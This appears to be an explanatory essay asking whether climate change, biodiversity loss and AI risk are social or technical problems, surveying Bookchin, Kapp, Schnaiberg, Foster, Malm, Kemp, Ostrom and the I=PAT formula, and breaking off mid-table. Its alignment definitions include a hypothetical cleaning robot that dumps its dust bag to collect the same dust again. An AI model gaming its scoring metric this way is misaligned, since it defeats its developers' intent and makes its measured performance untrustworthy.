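# Do global problems come from social and economic relations, and is AI risk a social or a technical problem?

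## What does it mean to say that a global problem is social rather than technical?

Climate change, the loss of species and the possible dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are global problems because their effects cross every border. People who study them disagree about whether they are social or technical problems. Some look for the source in how societies organise ownership, work and power. Others look for it in what nobody yet knows how to do well enough, such as run heavy industry without fossil fuels or build a very capable machine that reliably does what its makers want.

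In *What Is Social Ecology?*, the American political theorist Murray Bookchin (1993) wrote that nearly all present ecological problems "arise from deep-seated social problems", apart from the damage caused by natural catastrophes. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) criticized writers on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all kinds of thinking) for framing its risks as a technical challenge rather than a political one. According to Pueyo, most of the research looked for ways to match a machine's goals to its programmer's and did not question the economic system around the machine.

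Both statements are ambiguous. A problem can "arise from" social arrangements in several senses, and people who agree that it does in one sense may disagree about the others.

### Some terms

*Social-economic relations* are the lasting arrangements of ownership, work, exchange, competition and authority in which people produce things and make decisions. A tenant and a landlord have such a relation. If the boiler breaks, the tenant feels the cold and the landlord decides about the repair, whoever the two people are.

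An *externality* is a harm that an activity does to people other than those who decide on it. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps the neighbours awake, but their lost sleep doesn't appear in the owner's accounts. A *coordination failure* is an outcome that all parties would prefer to avoid but that none can avoid by acting alone. When the front row at a concert stands up, the rows behind have to stand to see. Everyone ends up with the same view as before but less comfortable, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. The bar owner gains from the noise and will probably resist a rule against it, whereas nobody at the concert has a reason to oppose a rule that everyone sits.

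*Alignment* means that an AI system's behaviour and goals match a stated target, such as its developer's intentions. A video service's recommendation program that keeps people watching for hours is aligned if the company wanted that, even if the viewers regret it later. *Misalignment* is a departure from the target, whether or not it causes harm. Suppose a manufacturer wants clean floors and scores a cleaning robot by the dust it picks up, but the robot learns to empty its bag on the carpet and collect the same dust again. The robot is misaligned, although the damage is trivial. Calling a system aligned therefore requires naming the target. In the research Pueyo described, the target was the programmer's goals.

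### Three claims of different strength

Someone who calls a problem social may mean only that social and economic relations contribute to it. Hardly anyone would deny this weak *contribution claim* for most global problems. The *main-cause claim* is that the problem arises mainly from those relations rather than from a lack of knowledge or tools. This is what people usually mean by a social explanation. The *no-other-cure claim* is that no remedy will work unless it changes those relations.

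Bookchin makes the last two claims one right after the other. He traces ecological problems to social ones, then adds that people cannot resolve the ecological problems without dealing with problems inside society, and that efforts aimed elsewhere will be "more cosmetic than curative". He may be right, but this second step does not follow from the first and needs its own evidence.

Two counterfactual questions help distinguish the claims. Would the problem persist if social and economic relations changed but technology and knowledge stayed the same? Would it persist if technology and knowledge changed but those relations stayed the same?

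| Claim | Change the relations, hold the technology fixed | Change the technology, hold the relations fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The problem shrinks at least a little | Any result fits the claim |
| Main cause | The problem shrinks a great deal | The problem shrinks much less |
| No other cure | Any result fits, since social change might be necessary and still not be enough | The problem persists, whatever the new technology |

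The claim in the bottom row is the hardest to defend because it covers every possible tool, including those not yet invented. One working technology would refute it, and it can't be proved by listing technologies that failed. A more modest version, limited to the tools now available, is easier to defend. For AI, the first half of the test is whether systems built with today's methods would still depart from what people intend if their developers faced no commercial rivals. The second half is what harm would remain if today's firms had a proven method of alignment. Pueyo's thought experiment about superintelligence in a market economy has roughly this second setup.

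The main-cause claim has a difficulty of its own, and geneticists met it long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a two-way test for height. Take two students, one 6′2″ and the other 4′2″, clone both, and raise each clone in the other student's environment. If each clone grows to the height of its original, genes account for the difference. If the heights swap, the environment does. The likeliest result lies somewhere between, and then it is tempting to ask for percentages. The simple formula for them treats the variation in a population as a sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. A fuller one is

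*V*(total) = *V*(genes) + *V*(environment) + *V*(interaction) + covariance of genes and environment.

The interaction term accounts for the possibility that the same environment may affect different genotypes differently. The covariance term reflects that some genotypes are more common in some environments. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that neither term is small enough to ignore, and that the usual statistics therefore cannot separate the contributions of genes and environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology have agreed with him, though some continue to disagree.

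Both extra terms have counterparts in the dispute about global problems. Suppose a factory poisons a river because its solvent is toxic and because the law lets the owner dump it. Either a harmless solvent or a ban on dumping would prevent all of the damage. Each factor therefore accounts for all of the harm, the shares add up to 200 per cent, and the question of which is the main cause has no answer. Covariance arises if competitive economies also tend to build the most powerful technology. It is then hard to tell from comparing countries whether the economy or the technology did the damage.

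People often single out one cause of an event that had several, which philosophers call causal selection. *Causation and Genetic Diseases*, a research project described on researchportal.be, gives the example of a house fire that everyone blames on a short circuit, although the fire also needed oxygen and something to burn. An electrician would name the wiring, while a tenants' union might name the landlord who had put off replacing it, and neither would be wrong. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), philosophers agree that the choice has something to do with the explainer's interests, but disagree about whether that makes it capricious. It need not be capricious if the explainer states the purpose of the explanation, but people who simply assert that capitalism or bad engineering is "the" cause of something usually don't state one.

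Saying that a global problem comes from social relations may also leave the intervention unspecified. Woodward and Kendler (2023), writing about genetics, point out that a causal claim about a varied population concerns an average effect and requires some account of what intervening on that population would involve. "Change the relations" doesn't provide that account, because a carbon tax, workers on company boards and an end to private ownership of industry would all count as changes, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

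### When the cause and the cure are of different kinds

Even a correct account of a problem's cause may be a poor guide to solving it. Phenylketonuria is the standard example. People with this disease inherit faulty copies of a gene needed to break down phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein, so phenylalanine builds up in their blood. According to *Genetic etiology and clinical challenges of phenylketonuria*, the untreated disease causes severe and irreversible intellectual disability, often with epilepsy. Doctors treat it with a lifelong diet low in natural protein and a supplement free of phenylalanine, without changing the gene.

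So a genetic disease has a dietary remedy. Arguably, the disease was never purely genetic. *The PAH gene, phenylketonuria, and a paradigm shift* (2007) traces it to both nature and nurture, since the phenylalanine comes from normal food. On that view, the case resembles the river, where removing either factor removes the harm. Doctors call the disease genetic because nearly everyone eats protein and very few people carry two faulty copies of the gene.

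The diet also depends on a lot of social organisation. It should begin before a baby is ten days old, so somebody has to test every newborn. Robert Guthrie made that practical more than sixty years ago with a cheap test on a dried spot of blood. In *International Survey on Phenylketonuria Newborn Screening*, Trampuž, Schielen and colleagues (2025) asked screening centres, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, how they use such tests. Most of the 23 participants they analysed took the sample 48 to 72 hours after birth, but the phenylalanine concentration at which they start the diet ranged from 121 to 600 micromoles per litre. A further reply came from Kosovo, which had no screening programme.

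Smallpox spread through social conditions, but a technical remedy, vaccination, ended it. The disease passed between people in close contact, so crowding, trade and conquest spread it, and the poor were least able to keep away. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980, though property, wages and class divisions had changed little.

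A defender of the social explanation can fairly reply that doctors had a smallpox vaccine from the 1790s, yet the disease persisted for almost two centuries. Eradicating it took an international campaign, to which the United States and the Soviet Union both contributed in the middle of the Cold War. This is a good argument against the view that inventing a remedy is enough, but it gives less support to the no-other-cure claim. The campaign was a social achievement, but neither superpower had to change who owned its factories to take part. People who argue about "social solutions" often conflate organising people to deliver a remedy with changing the relations that helped to spread the disease.

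### Looking behind the immediate cause

The best case for looking past immediate causes also comes from medicine. *La interconexión de la investigación médica y la social* (de la Hoz-Restrepo, 2024) recounts how the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow investigated typhus among Silesian miners in the mid-nineteenth century and concluded that the causes were more social than medical. He blamed extreme poverty, dirt and malnutrition. This could be taken to mean that a richer society would eventually solve the problem by providing sanitation and food. The sociologist Charles Kadushin reasoned this way in 1964, arguing that sanitation, immunisation and access to doctors had improved so much that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely than others to fall ill.

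He was wrong, and Link and Phelan (1995) proposed a theory of why in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*. The old infectious diseases had declined dramatically, but the health gap between classes remained and, by some measures, grew. New links between class and health had replaced the old ones, and smoking became one of them. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. Once the danger of cigarettes became known, people of higher status were more likely to quit.

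Link and Phelan call a social condition a *fundamental cause* of disease when it controls access to resources, such as money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections, that people can use to avoid risks or reduce the consequences of illness. These resources are useful against many different dangers. Phelan and Link (2015) give the example of a person with more resources who can avoid districts where cholera is spreading and, in another era, can eat well, exercise and find a good cardiologist. The social condition therefore affects many diseases through many risk factors, and closing one pathway leaves the others open. Link and Phelan concede that if no new diseases, risks, treatments or knowledge ever appeared, the health gap between people with more and fewer resources would shrink with each pathway that doctors closed.

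*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) comes close to the counterfactual test of this theory. It covers 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. The "padres" had university degrees and often held leading positions, while the "brothers" worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. All had the same housing, similar food and equal access to medical care. In the general population, the gap in life expectancy between people of high and low status is typically five to ten years. Among the monks, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the six birth cohorts, even though the main causes of death changed greatly over the period.

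The result is striking, though slightly weaker than it sounds. The oldest cohort had only 58 men, and in it the padres died on average 6.5 years later than the brothers, a difference as large as the one outside the monastery. With so few men, this may be chance. The finding rests on the larger cohorts. Among the 890 monks born from 1900 to 1919, the brothers who had died had lived about a year longer than the padres. Monasteries also turned away the sick, and monastic life differs from ordinary life in so many ways that nobody can tell which of them protected the brothers. Padres still ran the monasteries, but their higher rank had lost most of its effect on how long they lived.

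The test can also be run in reverse, by improving access to treatment without changing the class structure. Scotland has universal health care, which ought to narrow the class gap in deaths that good care can prevent. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* found that relative inequality in those deaths was no smaller than in deaths from all causes, and among men it was sometimes larger. Other evidence fits less well with the theory that unequal resources drive class gaps in mortality. Schmitz and colleagues mention findings that these gaps are not necessarily wider in countries with more economic inequality.

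The theory concerns the gap in health between classes, which can persist while everyone's health improves. Link and Phelan grant that work on immediate risks can make the public healthier. Their theory therefore supports the claim that inequality in health can be cured only by addressing its social cause, but it doesn't support the same claim about disease. Anyone who applies the theory to climate change first has to decide whether the problem is the total damage or who suffers it. They would also have to identify what corresponds to the transferable resource, and show that the harm returns through a new mechanism after the old one is blocked.

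A fundamental cause also doesn't have to be social. Link and Phelan remark in a note that the immune system might count as a biological one, since it too affects many diseases through many mechanisms. By the same reasoning, a gap in engineering knowledge could be a fundamental cause. If nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend, failures might keep returning in new forms after each repair, no matter who owns the systems.

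The question "technical or social?" can therefore be about causes, remedies, or who has the authority to decide. Phenylketonuria is ordinarily said to have a mainly genetic cause, and its remedy is a diet and a public screening programme. Biochemistry helps determine when to start the diet, but not who should make that choice or who should pay for the tests. With AI, someone could consistently believe that the danger comes from missing engineering knowledge, that the most useful remedy for the present is a law, and that elected governments should write it. Someone else could, just as consistently, blame competition between firms and still put more hope in a technical discovery than in any reform.

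## How are economic and social arrangements said to cause ecological and other global crises?

Writers who attribute ecological damage to social and economic relations disagree about which relations cause it. Some trace the problem back to chiefs and patriarchs thousands of years ago, others to British cotton mills in the 1830s. Several extend the argument to war, disease and dangerous technology, where they disagree even more.

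### Domination and the market

Bookchin traces the ecological crisis to hierarchy and, later in history, to markets. In his reconstruction of the earliest human communities, men and women, young and old, depended on each other and nobody ruled. Custom guaranteed everyone the means of life, whether or not they worked, and let anyone use land or tools that nobody else was using. Then elders acquired privileges, men sidelined women as populations grew and wars spread, and male elites came to command other men as well. Bookchin argues that people began to think of nature as something to rule only after they had begun to rule each other. In one of his examples, early hunters pleaded with the chief spirit of the game to send an animal towards the spear, while later hunters used magic spells meant to force it.

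This sets Bookchin apart from Marxists, who tend to explain ruling classes by the surplus that better tools made possible. He objects that many communities with plenty of food never developed ruling classes. Men have also dominated women through every change of class system, so he doubts that abolishing classes would be enough to end hierarchy.

The newer part of Bookchin's account begins with the decline of the medieval guilds, which had controlled prices and competition. A successful merchant had usually bought land and lived like a gentleman. The industrial capitalist had to put profits back into the business because rivals were doing the same, a rule Bookchin calls "grow or die". A factory owner who pays for clean production has higher costs than a competitor who doesn't, earns less to invest and eventually goes under, however sincere the owner's convictions. Bookchin therefore expects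 little relief from a smaller population, since firms would persuade the remaining people to buy more. He expects no more from gentler technology, since people using axes that had hardly changed since the Bronze Age cut down England's forests to fuel iron forges.

The two parts of Bookchin's argument, hierarchy and the market, fit together less well than he suggests. If clean producers lose out in the market whatever they believe, the idea of dominating nature isn't needed to explain a modern factory's pollution. Hierarchy matters there only as history, because Bookchin thinks the market grew out of hierarchical societies. But hierarchy might explain the stripped hillsides of China and the Mediterranean, which capitalism can't explain because they are much older than industrial firms.

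"Grow or die" is also too strong if taken literally, since many bakeries and family hotels survive without growing. A weaker principle, *economic selection*, would support Bookchin's argument nearly as well. Firms that retain and reinvest more of their profit come to make up more of the economy, even if the others survive.

### Costs and jobs

In *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950), the economist K. William Kapp argued that firms make part of their profit by leaving other people to bear some of their costs. This can happen without economic growth. Suppose a paper mill sells a tonne of paper for £100 and spends £92 on wood, wages and machinery. Treating the waste water would cost another £12. The mill earns £8 a tonne if it discharges the water untreated into the river and loses £4 if it treats it. If every other mill discharges untreated water, the price of paper stays too low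 for a mill that treats its water to survive.

Most economists would call the damage an externality and recommend a tax equal to the harm. They have usually treated such cases as exceptions in a price system that otherwise works. Kapp thought they were normal, because a firm under pressure to cut costs can either reduce them or shift them to others, and shifting is often easier. He counted intangible damage and harm to future generations among the shifted costs, and he doubted that money could adequately represent either.

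Kapp's theory predicts damage wherever the law allows firms to shift costs onto others, even in a stagnant economy. It also predicts that a rule binding on every mill would help a great deal, because mills that avoided polluting would no longer be at a disadvantage. Bookchin could accept that such a rule would help the river, but he would add that the mills would keep expanding and do their damage somewhere the rule didn't apply.

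Neither theory explains why people who live beside a polluting factory so often want it to stay open. The American sociologist Allan Schnaiberg explained this with his theory of the "treadmill of production" in *The Environment* (1980). He later revised the theory with Kenneth Gould, Adam Weinberg and David Pellow (Foster and York, *Political Economy and the Environmental Crisis*, 2004). Lecture slides from the City University of New York, *Treadmill of production* (2024), break it into steps. Firms replace workers with machinery that runs on energy and chemicals. The displaced workers need jobs, and production has to expand to provide them. Each new job requires more energy and chemicals than the old one, so society ends up with the same number of jobs and more environmental damage.

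A little algebra shows how much growth this takes. If *Y* is output and *p* is output per worker, employment is

*L* = *Y* / *p*.

To keep employment, *L*, constant, output has to grow as fast as productivity. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, output must double in about 35 years to employ the same number of people. Total damage is *D* = *Y* × *d*, where *Y* is output and *d* is the damage per unit of output. If cleaner methods reduce *d* by 1 per cent a year, total damage still rises by about 40 per cent over those 35 years. It stays level only if *d* falls about as fast as productivity rises.

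Under the equation, working less is another way off the treadmill. If each worker produces twice as much per hour, everyone can keep a job at half the hours and output need not grow. Schnaiberg's theory therefore has to explain why societies don't do this, and its explanation is political. Companies want profit, governments want revenue and employment, and workers want wages and things to buy with them. According to CUNY's slides, all three therefore want growth. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because working hours in rich countries have fallen a lot since the nineteenth century, though not by enough to stop output from growing.

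Unlike Bookchin, Schnaiberg argues that workers and governments have their own reasons to keep the system going, which makes his theory less flattering to the people he hopes to persuade. The theory found little support in its early years, when the Reagan administration's anti-environmental policies dominated American politics (Leguizamon 2023, *Treadmill of production*).

### Soil and steam

In *The Treadmill of Accumulation*, John Bellamy Foster (2005) calls Schnaiberg's model the most influential framework in American environmental sociology and traces its roots to the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. Foster, a Marxist sociologist, had already found an ecological argument about manure in Marx's work.

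Marx took the chemistry from Justus von Liebig. Crops remove nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium from the soil. When people eat the harvest where it grew, most of these nutrients return to the field as waste. Large landowners and industrial employers had driven people off the land and into cities, so the nutrients in food sent to London ended up in the Thames. Farmers then had to buy replacements for them, and Britain imported bones from the continent and guano (bird droppings) from Peru, which moved the loss to other people's land. In 1999 Foster named this broken cycle the *metabolic rift*. The theory predicts that market agriculture will exhaust its soils and that each repair will draw on resources from elsewhere.

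In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from the air, and harvests grew enormously. This looks like a *technological fix*, a tool that removes or shrinks a problem without first changing social relations. Foster and writers who follow him argue that it only moved the rift. Fertiliser factories burn fossil fuel, and surplus nitrogen runs into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae and leaves fish without oxygen. Link and Phelan found the same kind of returning harm in the case of class and health. But hunger and polluted estuaries are not problems of the same size, and the theory gives no way of comparing them.

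It is also unclear how much of the rift is due to capitalism. Liebig thought the sewers of ancient Rome had ruined the Roman peasantry, and Rome was not capitalist. Moving food to cities without returning the waste exhausts the soil, and any society with large cities might do that. Foster's best reply is probably that production for profit spread the practice worldwide and gave landowners a reason to ignore it.

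The American economist James O'Connor asked how such damage affects capitalism itself. Marxists already had a theory of crisis in which employers hold down wages and workers then can't afford to buy what the employers produce. In 1988 O'Connor proposed a "second contradiction", in which crisis comes from rising costs. Every firm relies on healthy workers, usable land and water, and functioning cities. Firms don't produce these conditions as goods for sale, and each firm gains by degrading them. Eventually workers get sick, raw materials become more expensive and roads become congested, which raises firms' costs and lowers profits across the economy. Governments then have to step in to restore the conditions, and people begin to argue publicly about how to manage them.

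O'Connor's mechanism starts out like Kapp's, except that the mill owners as a group end up paying for the damage to the river. Foster objected that this need not happen, because owners may go on making money for a very long time while the damage accumulates, particularly if it falls on the poor or on people not yet born. They disagree about something observable. O'Connor's theory implies that ecological damage should reduce profits and provoke a crisis, whereas on Foster's view the damage could become irreversible before investors noticed anything.

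The Swedish scholar Andreas Malm traced the origin of the fossil economy in a 2013 article and the book *Fossil Capital* (2016). British cotton manufacturers switched from water wheels to steam engines mainly in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Malm argues that water was still plentiful and cost less per unit of power than coal, so neither scarcity nor price explains the switch.

He argues that steam's advantage was that it gave owners more control over workers. A water mill had to stand by a river, often far from any town, so its owner had to attract workers, house them and worry about losing them. A steam engine could stand in Manchester, where people who needed work and were used to factory discipline lived nearby. Rivers also ran low in dry weather. Owners had made up the lost time with very long working days, but Parliament had begun to restrict working hours. Shared reservoirs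 could have steadied the flow, but many manufacturers were unwilling to divide the costs with competitors and submit to common rules about the water.

An economist might reply that labour is a cost too, and that steam was cheaper once wages, housing and strikes were included. I don't think Malm needs to deny this. His point is that steam was cheaper because some people owned mills and others had to look for work in them. This claim is therefore narrower than Bookchin's and easier to check. It implies that owners may choose a dirtier source of energy even when a clean, cheap one is available, if the dirtier one gives them a more manageable workforce. It explains much less about why people today drive cars or heat their homes with gas.

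### Growth as a goal

*Post-growth* writers, including advocates of degrowth, say rich countries should not aim to increase their gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of everything a country produces in a year. The collapse researcher Luke Kemp lists their arguments in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023). They argue that endless growth is impossible on a finite planet, that an expanding economy can't become clean quickly enough to limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C, and that growth doesn't make people happier or help them flourish.

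The argument that economic growth must end because the planet is finite is weaker than it looks, since GDP measures money, not tonnes of material. After 350 years of growth at 2 per cent, GDP would be about a thousand times larger. To keep material use level, each pound's worth of output would have to use a thousandth of the material it uses now. That is hard to imagine for food and houses, but a government can learn very little from it about the next thirty years.

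For those years, the argument about speed matters more. It depends on *decoupling*, which is relative when output grows faster than damage and absolute when damage falls while output grows. According to Kemp, post-growth writers maintain that no country has decoupled its material consumption from growth, while critics answer that absolute decoupling of emissions is already happening. Both could be true, since one claim is about materials and the other about emissions. Kemp considers the whole debate probably unresolvable, because no evidence can rule out a future invention, and none can confirm the limits to growth until a collapse is under way. That seems right about the distant future but too pessimistic about speed, because climate targets have dates against which the pace of decoupling can be checked.

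Even the third reason, if correct, shows only that growth is not worth much to rich countries. It doesn't explain why they keep pursuing it. To explain that, post-growth writers usually borrow from Schnaiberg and add that pensions, debts and public budgets also depend on growth. Some conclude that capitalism has to end. Others would keep private firms and change governments' aims, so the post-growth diagnosis need not be anti-capitalist.

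In December 2024, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for its member governments, published a related diagnosis in its Transformative Change Assessment. The assessment names three underlying causes of biodiversity loss: people's disconnection from nature and domination over nature and other people, the concentration of power and wealth, and the priority that societies give to short-term, individual and material gains. The point about domination is close to Bookchin's view, and the one about short-term gain is consistent with Kapp's.

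Capitalism is not on the list. Governments approve the summaries of IPBES assessments line by line, and the members at the time included the United States and China, so the wording had to be acceptable to governments with very different economic systems. Their approval makes the claim harder to dismiss as the view of a few radicals, but it doesn't test whether the causes work as claimed. The assessment also lists limited access to clean technologies among the obstacles to change, so it treats social and economic relations as fundamental without claiming that technology doesn't matter.

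### From ecology to war, disease and new technology

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on catastrophic risk, says in a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 7*) that the many possible catastrophes all result from a few "generator functions", by which he means underlying patterns that keep producing new dangers. He describes two of them in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on the website Civilization Emerging.

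One proposed cause is rivalry combined with rapidly improving technology. If one party can win only when another loses, each has a reason to use any tactic that works, and a party that refuses falls behind. The writer Scott Alexander calls a similar trap "Moloch". As technology improves, the possible losses grow from the losing side's valley in a war fought with spears to everything everybody has in one fought with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The other proposed cause resembles the metabolic rift. Industrial societies keep replacing systems that repair themselves, such as forests, with ones that need maintenance, such as power stations, while using up the living systems on which both depend.

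Schmachtenberger applies this to particular industries in *When the System Is the Source of the Problems*, also on Civilization Emerging. Lasting peace would bankrupt arms manufacturers, so they have a reason to lobby against it. A for-profit health system earns nothing from healthy people, and it earns more from managing an illness than from curing it. By the same reasoning, companies would invest too little in preparing for a pandemic that may never come. Most of his examples come from capitalism, but he regards socialism and communism as versions of the same underlying system.

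He concludes that a civilisation which keeps these patterns will inevitably destroy itself, and this does not follow from rivalry alone. If the chance of a fatal disaster is *q* in every year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, and the chance of survival approaches zero over time. If the annual risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, as treaties and safeguards improve, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. Schmachtenberger has to show that rivalry prevents the risk from falling like this, but his examples show only that rivalry often increases it.

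Kemp also sees a common source, but he thinks far fewer people are responsible. In a 2025 interview in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he attributes nuclear weapons, climate change and AI to a small number of secretive, wealthy and powerful groups, which he calls "agents of doom". In his account, these groups profit from activities that make a catastrophe more likely, even if they don't want one, and use their power to prevent anyone from stopping those activities. *Who shapes global risk*, a review on an online forum, describes earlier attempts to catalogue the individuals and groups who might destroy the world on purpose or by accident.

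Climate change is Kemp's most detailed case. He reports that the fossil-fuel industry funded doubt about climate science for decades, and that Exxon used an industry association to coordinate resistance to climate policy from the 1980s. He also rejects the usual view that countries are stuck in a coordination failure in which nobody wants to act first, which puts him in real disagreement with Schmachtenberger. A country that burns less coal and oil gets cleaner air, whatever its neighbours do, and Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. If most emissions cuts leave the country that makes them better off, rivalry between countries can't be the main obstacle, and the obvious suspects are the people who profit from delay.

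Kemp's figures only partly support his thesis. The evidence about lobbying fits it much better than the evidence about emissions does. The richest tenth of humanity produced 52 per cent of cumulative emissions between 1990 and 2015. That is a very unequal share, but this group includes more than 600 million people, most of whom have never lobbied anyone. Ten countries or other national emitters account for over three quarters of historical emissions, but they are not secretive groups either.

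Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, including Kemp, combine the two views in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025). They observe that a small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel, that the world economy makes this very profitable, and that the demand comes from billions of people whose choices are constrained. They insist that describing the system does not excuse the companies.

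In their larger argument, they distinguish a *hazard*, such as a drought or a new virus, from *vulnerability*, the degree to which a society suffers when the hazard arrives. They argue that much of the danger of a global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that both arise inside the global system. Air travel can carry a virus to every continent in a few days, and a shortage of hospital beds can then turn the outbreak into a disaster. Kemp gives the much older example of Caracol, a Mayan city that experienced two similar droughts. It came through one with few signs of breakdown. By the time of the other, war and inequality had divided the city, and the drought coincided with a lasting crisis.

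Arnscheidt and colleagues define the global system as all the economic, social, political and cultural relations that connect people worldwide, together with the people and the materials they use. Nearly every danger involves a system defined this broadly, so their framework is useful for finding weak points. But it gives little support to a social explanation in the stronger sense, because it doesn't distinguish the relations that cause most of the damage from those that are merely present.

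### What each account would change

| Account | What it mainly blames | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Social ecology | Hierarchy, with market competition as its modern form | Relations of command everywhere, as well as economic class |
| Cost-shifting | Private firms that can leave their costs to others | The rules and public controls on production |
| Treadmill of production | Shared dependence on growth | Who decides about investment, and how people get a living |
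| Metabolic rift, second contradiction, fossil capital | Capitalism | Ownership and control of land and industry |
| Post-growth | GDP growth as a goal, and dependence on it | National goals, working hours and welfare |
| Generator functions | Rivalry in general | The ways in which one party gains from another's loss |
| Agents of doom | Concentrated and unchecked power | The political power of a few organisations |
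| Hazards within the global system | Connections that spread and amplify harm | Vulnerability as well as the hazards |

Some of these remedies are much more modest than others. Kapp wanted democratic planning that would prevent the damage, whereas a tax only charges for it afterwards. *K. William Kapp's social theory of social costs* (Berger, 2015) describes this as a defence of rational planning in the long dispute over whether a socialist economy could calculate sensibly. A ban on dumping waste already does a little of what Kapp had in mind. Leguizamon, following Schnaiberg's school, argues that local protests have to join up across regions and borders, since workers otherwise compete for jobs by giving up their health. In Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, Schmachtenberger accepts that enormous investment might slow the dangers one at a time, but he thinks they remain inevitable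 until the underlying patterns change.

If private profit causes the ecological damage from a country's oil company, nationalising the company should reduce that damage. Malm and Foster would first ask whether the public really controls the company or whether its managers still sell as much oil as they can on the world market. Kapp would ask whether anyone can make the company take account of harm to people downwind. Bookchin would point out that the managers still give the orders, and Kemp that a state company can be as secretive as a private one. Schmachtenberger would expect little improvement as long as the government needs the oil money to keep up with rival states.

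The remedies can also conflict. An agreement to end dangerous rivalry between states probably needs an authority that can enforce it against powerful governments. Bookchin wanted to abolish that kind of authority, and Kemp would worry about who controlled it.

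## How well does the evidence support a social explanation of ecological crises?

Many environmentalists of the late 1960s blamed ecological damage on overpopulation rather than on hierarchy or capitalism. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and said it was already too late to stop the death rate from rising. Another biologist, Barry Commoner, replied in *The Closing Circle* (1971) that the American population had grown much too slowly to explain the country's pollution. He blamed the products and methods that industry had adopted since the Second World War.

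### Population, commons and wealth

One of Commoner's examples was beer bottles. Between 1950 and 1967, the American population grew by about 30 per cent and each person drank about 5 per cent more beer. Throwaway bottles replaced returnable ones, so the same amount of beer took about five times as many bottles. The number of bottles rose nearly sevenfold, and population growth looked like a minor factor. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren objected that these factors multiply one another. With a constant population, bottle use would have risen to about 5.3 times the 1950 figure instead of 6.9 times. The extra people therefore accounted for more bottles than the whole country had used in 1950.

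Commoner argued that manufacturers moved from soap to detergents because detergents earned them more, not simply because they made a technical mistake. His explanation is social, although it sounds technological, and it is close to Kapp's.

The famine that Ehrlich predicted never came. According to *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023), famine deaths fell from around 50 per 100,000 people in the 1960s to about 0.5 in the 2010s, largely because of fertiliser and trade. The economists Ester Boserup and Julian Simon had argued that population growth prompts such innovations. But the failed forecast about food doesn't settle whether population growth causes pollution, since the people whom fertiliser kept alive also needed fuel.

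In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described how people can ruin a resource they share. Suppose ten herders use one pasture, and another cow would earn its owner £100 but do £150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, £15, and so adds the cow. The other nine reason the same way, and they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin concluded that people had to divide up the commons as private property or agree to coercion.

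The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a resource often manage it without private owners or an outside authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Ostrom also studied commons that failed. The commons that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitoring, mild penalties for a first offence and rules that the users could change.

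Her cases come close to testing the effect of changing social relations while technology stays the same, because villages with much the same cows and grass could keep or ruin a pasture depending on their rules. They are good evidence that social relations matter, and evidence against the idea that only private owners or a strong state can prevent damage. They are less encouraging about the climate, because the people of Törbel could count each other's cows, while the atmosphere has about eight billion users and many of the people climate damage will hurt most are not yet born.

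*Ecological modernisation*, a theory that Joseph Huber, Martin Jänicke and other German social scientists developed in the 1980s, is more optimistic about industrial societies. According to this theory, regulation, science and public pressure will make firms redesign production while the market remains in place. Economists have a simpler version, the *environmental Kuznets curve*, in which pollution rises as a country gets richer and then falls. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found this pattern for several air and water pollutants in 1995, but it fits carbon dioxide (CO2) badly. In *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions*, Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond (2024) examined data from 164 countries, some of it going back to 1822. They found that the link between income and emissions per person has weakened over time, but higher income still generally goes with higher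 emissions, and only some high-income countries have reversed the relationship. This result is evidence against the belief that wealth alone will reduce pollution, but it is compatible with ecological modernisation, which relies on political reform.

### An equation that names no culprit

The dispute between Ehrlich, Holdren and Commoner led to a formula that environmental researchers still use:

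*I* = *P* × *A* × *T*.

In the formula *I* = *P* × *A* × *T*, *I* is environmental impact, *P* is population, *A* is affluence (output per person) and *T* is technology, measured as impact per unit of output. For carbon dioxide, this means that emissions equal population times GDP per person times emissions per pound of GDP. Population and GDP cancel out, leaving emissions on both sides, so the formula is true by definition and no observation could contradict it.

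It is useful for checking whether a plan adds up. Suppose output (*P* × *A*) grows by 2.5 per cent a year and emissions have to fall by 5 per cent. Emissions per unit of output must then change by a factor of 0.95 / 1.025 = 0.927, a fall of about 7.3 per cent a year. Other growth rates give different answers:

| Yearly change in output | Fall in emissions per unit of output needed to cut emissions by 5% |
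|---|---|
| −2% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 5.0% |
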